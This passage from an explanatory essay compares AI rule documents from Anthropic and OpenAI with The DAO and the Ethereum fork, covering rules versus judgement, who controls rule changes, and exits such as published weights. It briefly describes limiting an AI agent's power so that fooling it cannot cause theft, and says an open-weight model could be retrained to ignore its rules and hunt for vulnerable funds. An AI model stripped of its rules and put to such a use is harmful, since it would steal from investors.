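According to Anthropic's constitution, clear rules make the most sense when errors would do serious damage, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, and when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. All three conditions apply to a fund that holds $150 million of other people's money, so by Anthropic's reasoning such a fund should not depend on a model's judgement alone.

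The two methods can check each other. A contract could limit withdrawals to 1% of the fund a day and pay each token only once, while an agent examines requests that satisfy the code but look wrong, such as the earlier example of one for 1,000 ether in return for worthless advice. The agent could only delay payments, so its false alarms couldn't cause a theft, and anyone who fooled it would still face the limits in the code. The DAO gave its curators a similar role, and this one has the same weakness because somebody must decide who can overrule a delay.

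### Who can change the rules

Anthropic calls its constitution a "perpetual work in progress" and expects parts of it to look wrong later. OpenAI also revises its document often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 August 2026 that, among other changes, clarified how models should handle false premises, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another on 29 October. Being able to correct mistakes is an advantage over The DAO, whose programmers could not edit the deployed contract even after they knew about the flaw.

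The same ability gives the developer a great deal of power. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company asks the public for comments and has made many changes in response, but outsiders cannot vote on changes or veto them. OpenAI argues that published rules limit its power because it has to make any change to them openly. However, a company can change a model's behaviour through training without changing the document. By contrast, in July 2016 anybody could read the code that would move The DAO's ether before deciding whether to run it.

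Ethereum's users could also refuse the fork, and those who did kept the old ledger as Ethereum Classic. How far a model's users can do something similar depends mainly on who runs the model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set in training, anyone with suitable hardware can run their own copy.

| | Ethereum in July 2016 | A model that its developer runs | A model with published weights |
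|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares a change | Ethereum's developers | The company | The company |
| Can a user keep the old version? | Yes, on Ethereum Classic | Only while the company offers it | Yes, on their own hardware |
| Does the old version depend on other users? | Yes, since a chain needs miners and its coins need buyers | No, but it depends on the company | No |

In one respect, published weights offer a better exit than Ethereum Classic did. A downloaded model works as well as before even if nobody else uses it, whereas a coin loses much of its value when most people leave its chain. However, the model's owner has to pay for the hardware and gets no later improvements except those they make themselves.

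Changing provider is easier for most people. OpenAI relies on competition to restrain the businesses that build on its models, trusting that those with overly restrictive rules will lose customers. Competition should limit OpenAI and Anthropic too, if their rivals offer something different. But a company that has spent months testing an agent on one model can't be sure that another will interpret the same instructions the same way. Leaving a provider also doesn't preserve the old model, so it is more like selling ether than staying on the old chain.

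Both companies have released their documents for anyone to copy and use. A competitor could train a model on the January 2026 constitution after Anthropic abandoned it. That would preserve the stated purposes, but the new model might interpret them differently, because its behaviour would also depend on its other training.

None of these exits helps the fund's other investors, who may never have chosen a model. They depend on the judgement of an agent that somebody else runs, just as someone whose account is emptied by a fork depends on which software other people install. Published weights can make their position worse, because a user who keeps an old model to escape a developer's new rules can also retrain it to ignore the purpose of any rule and send it to look for funds like The DAO.
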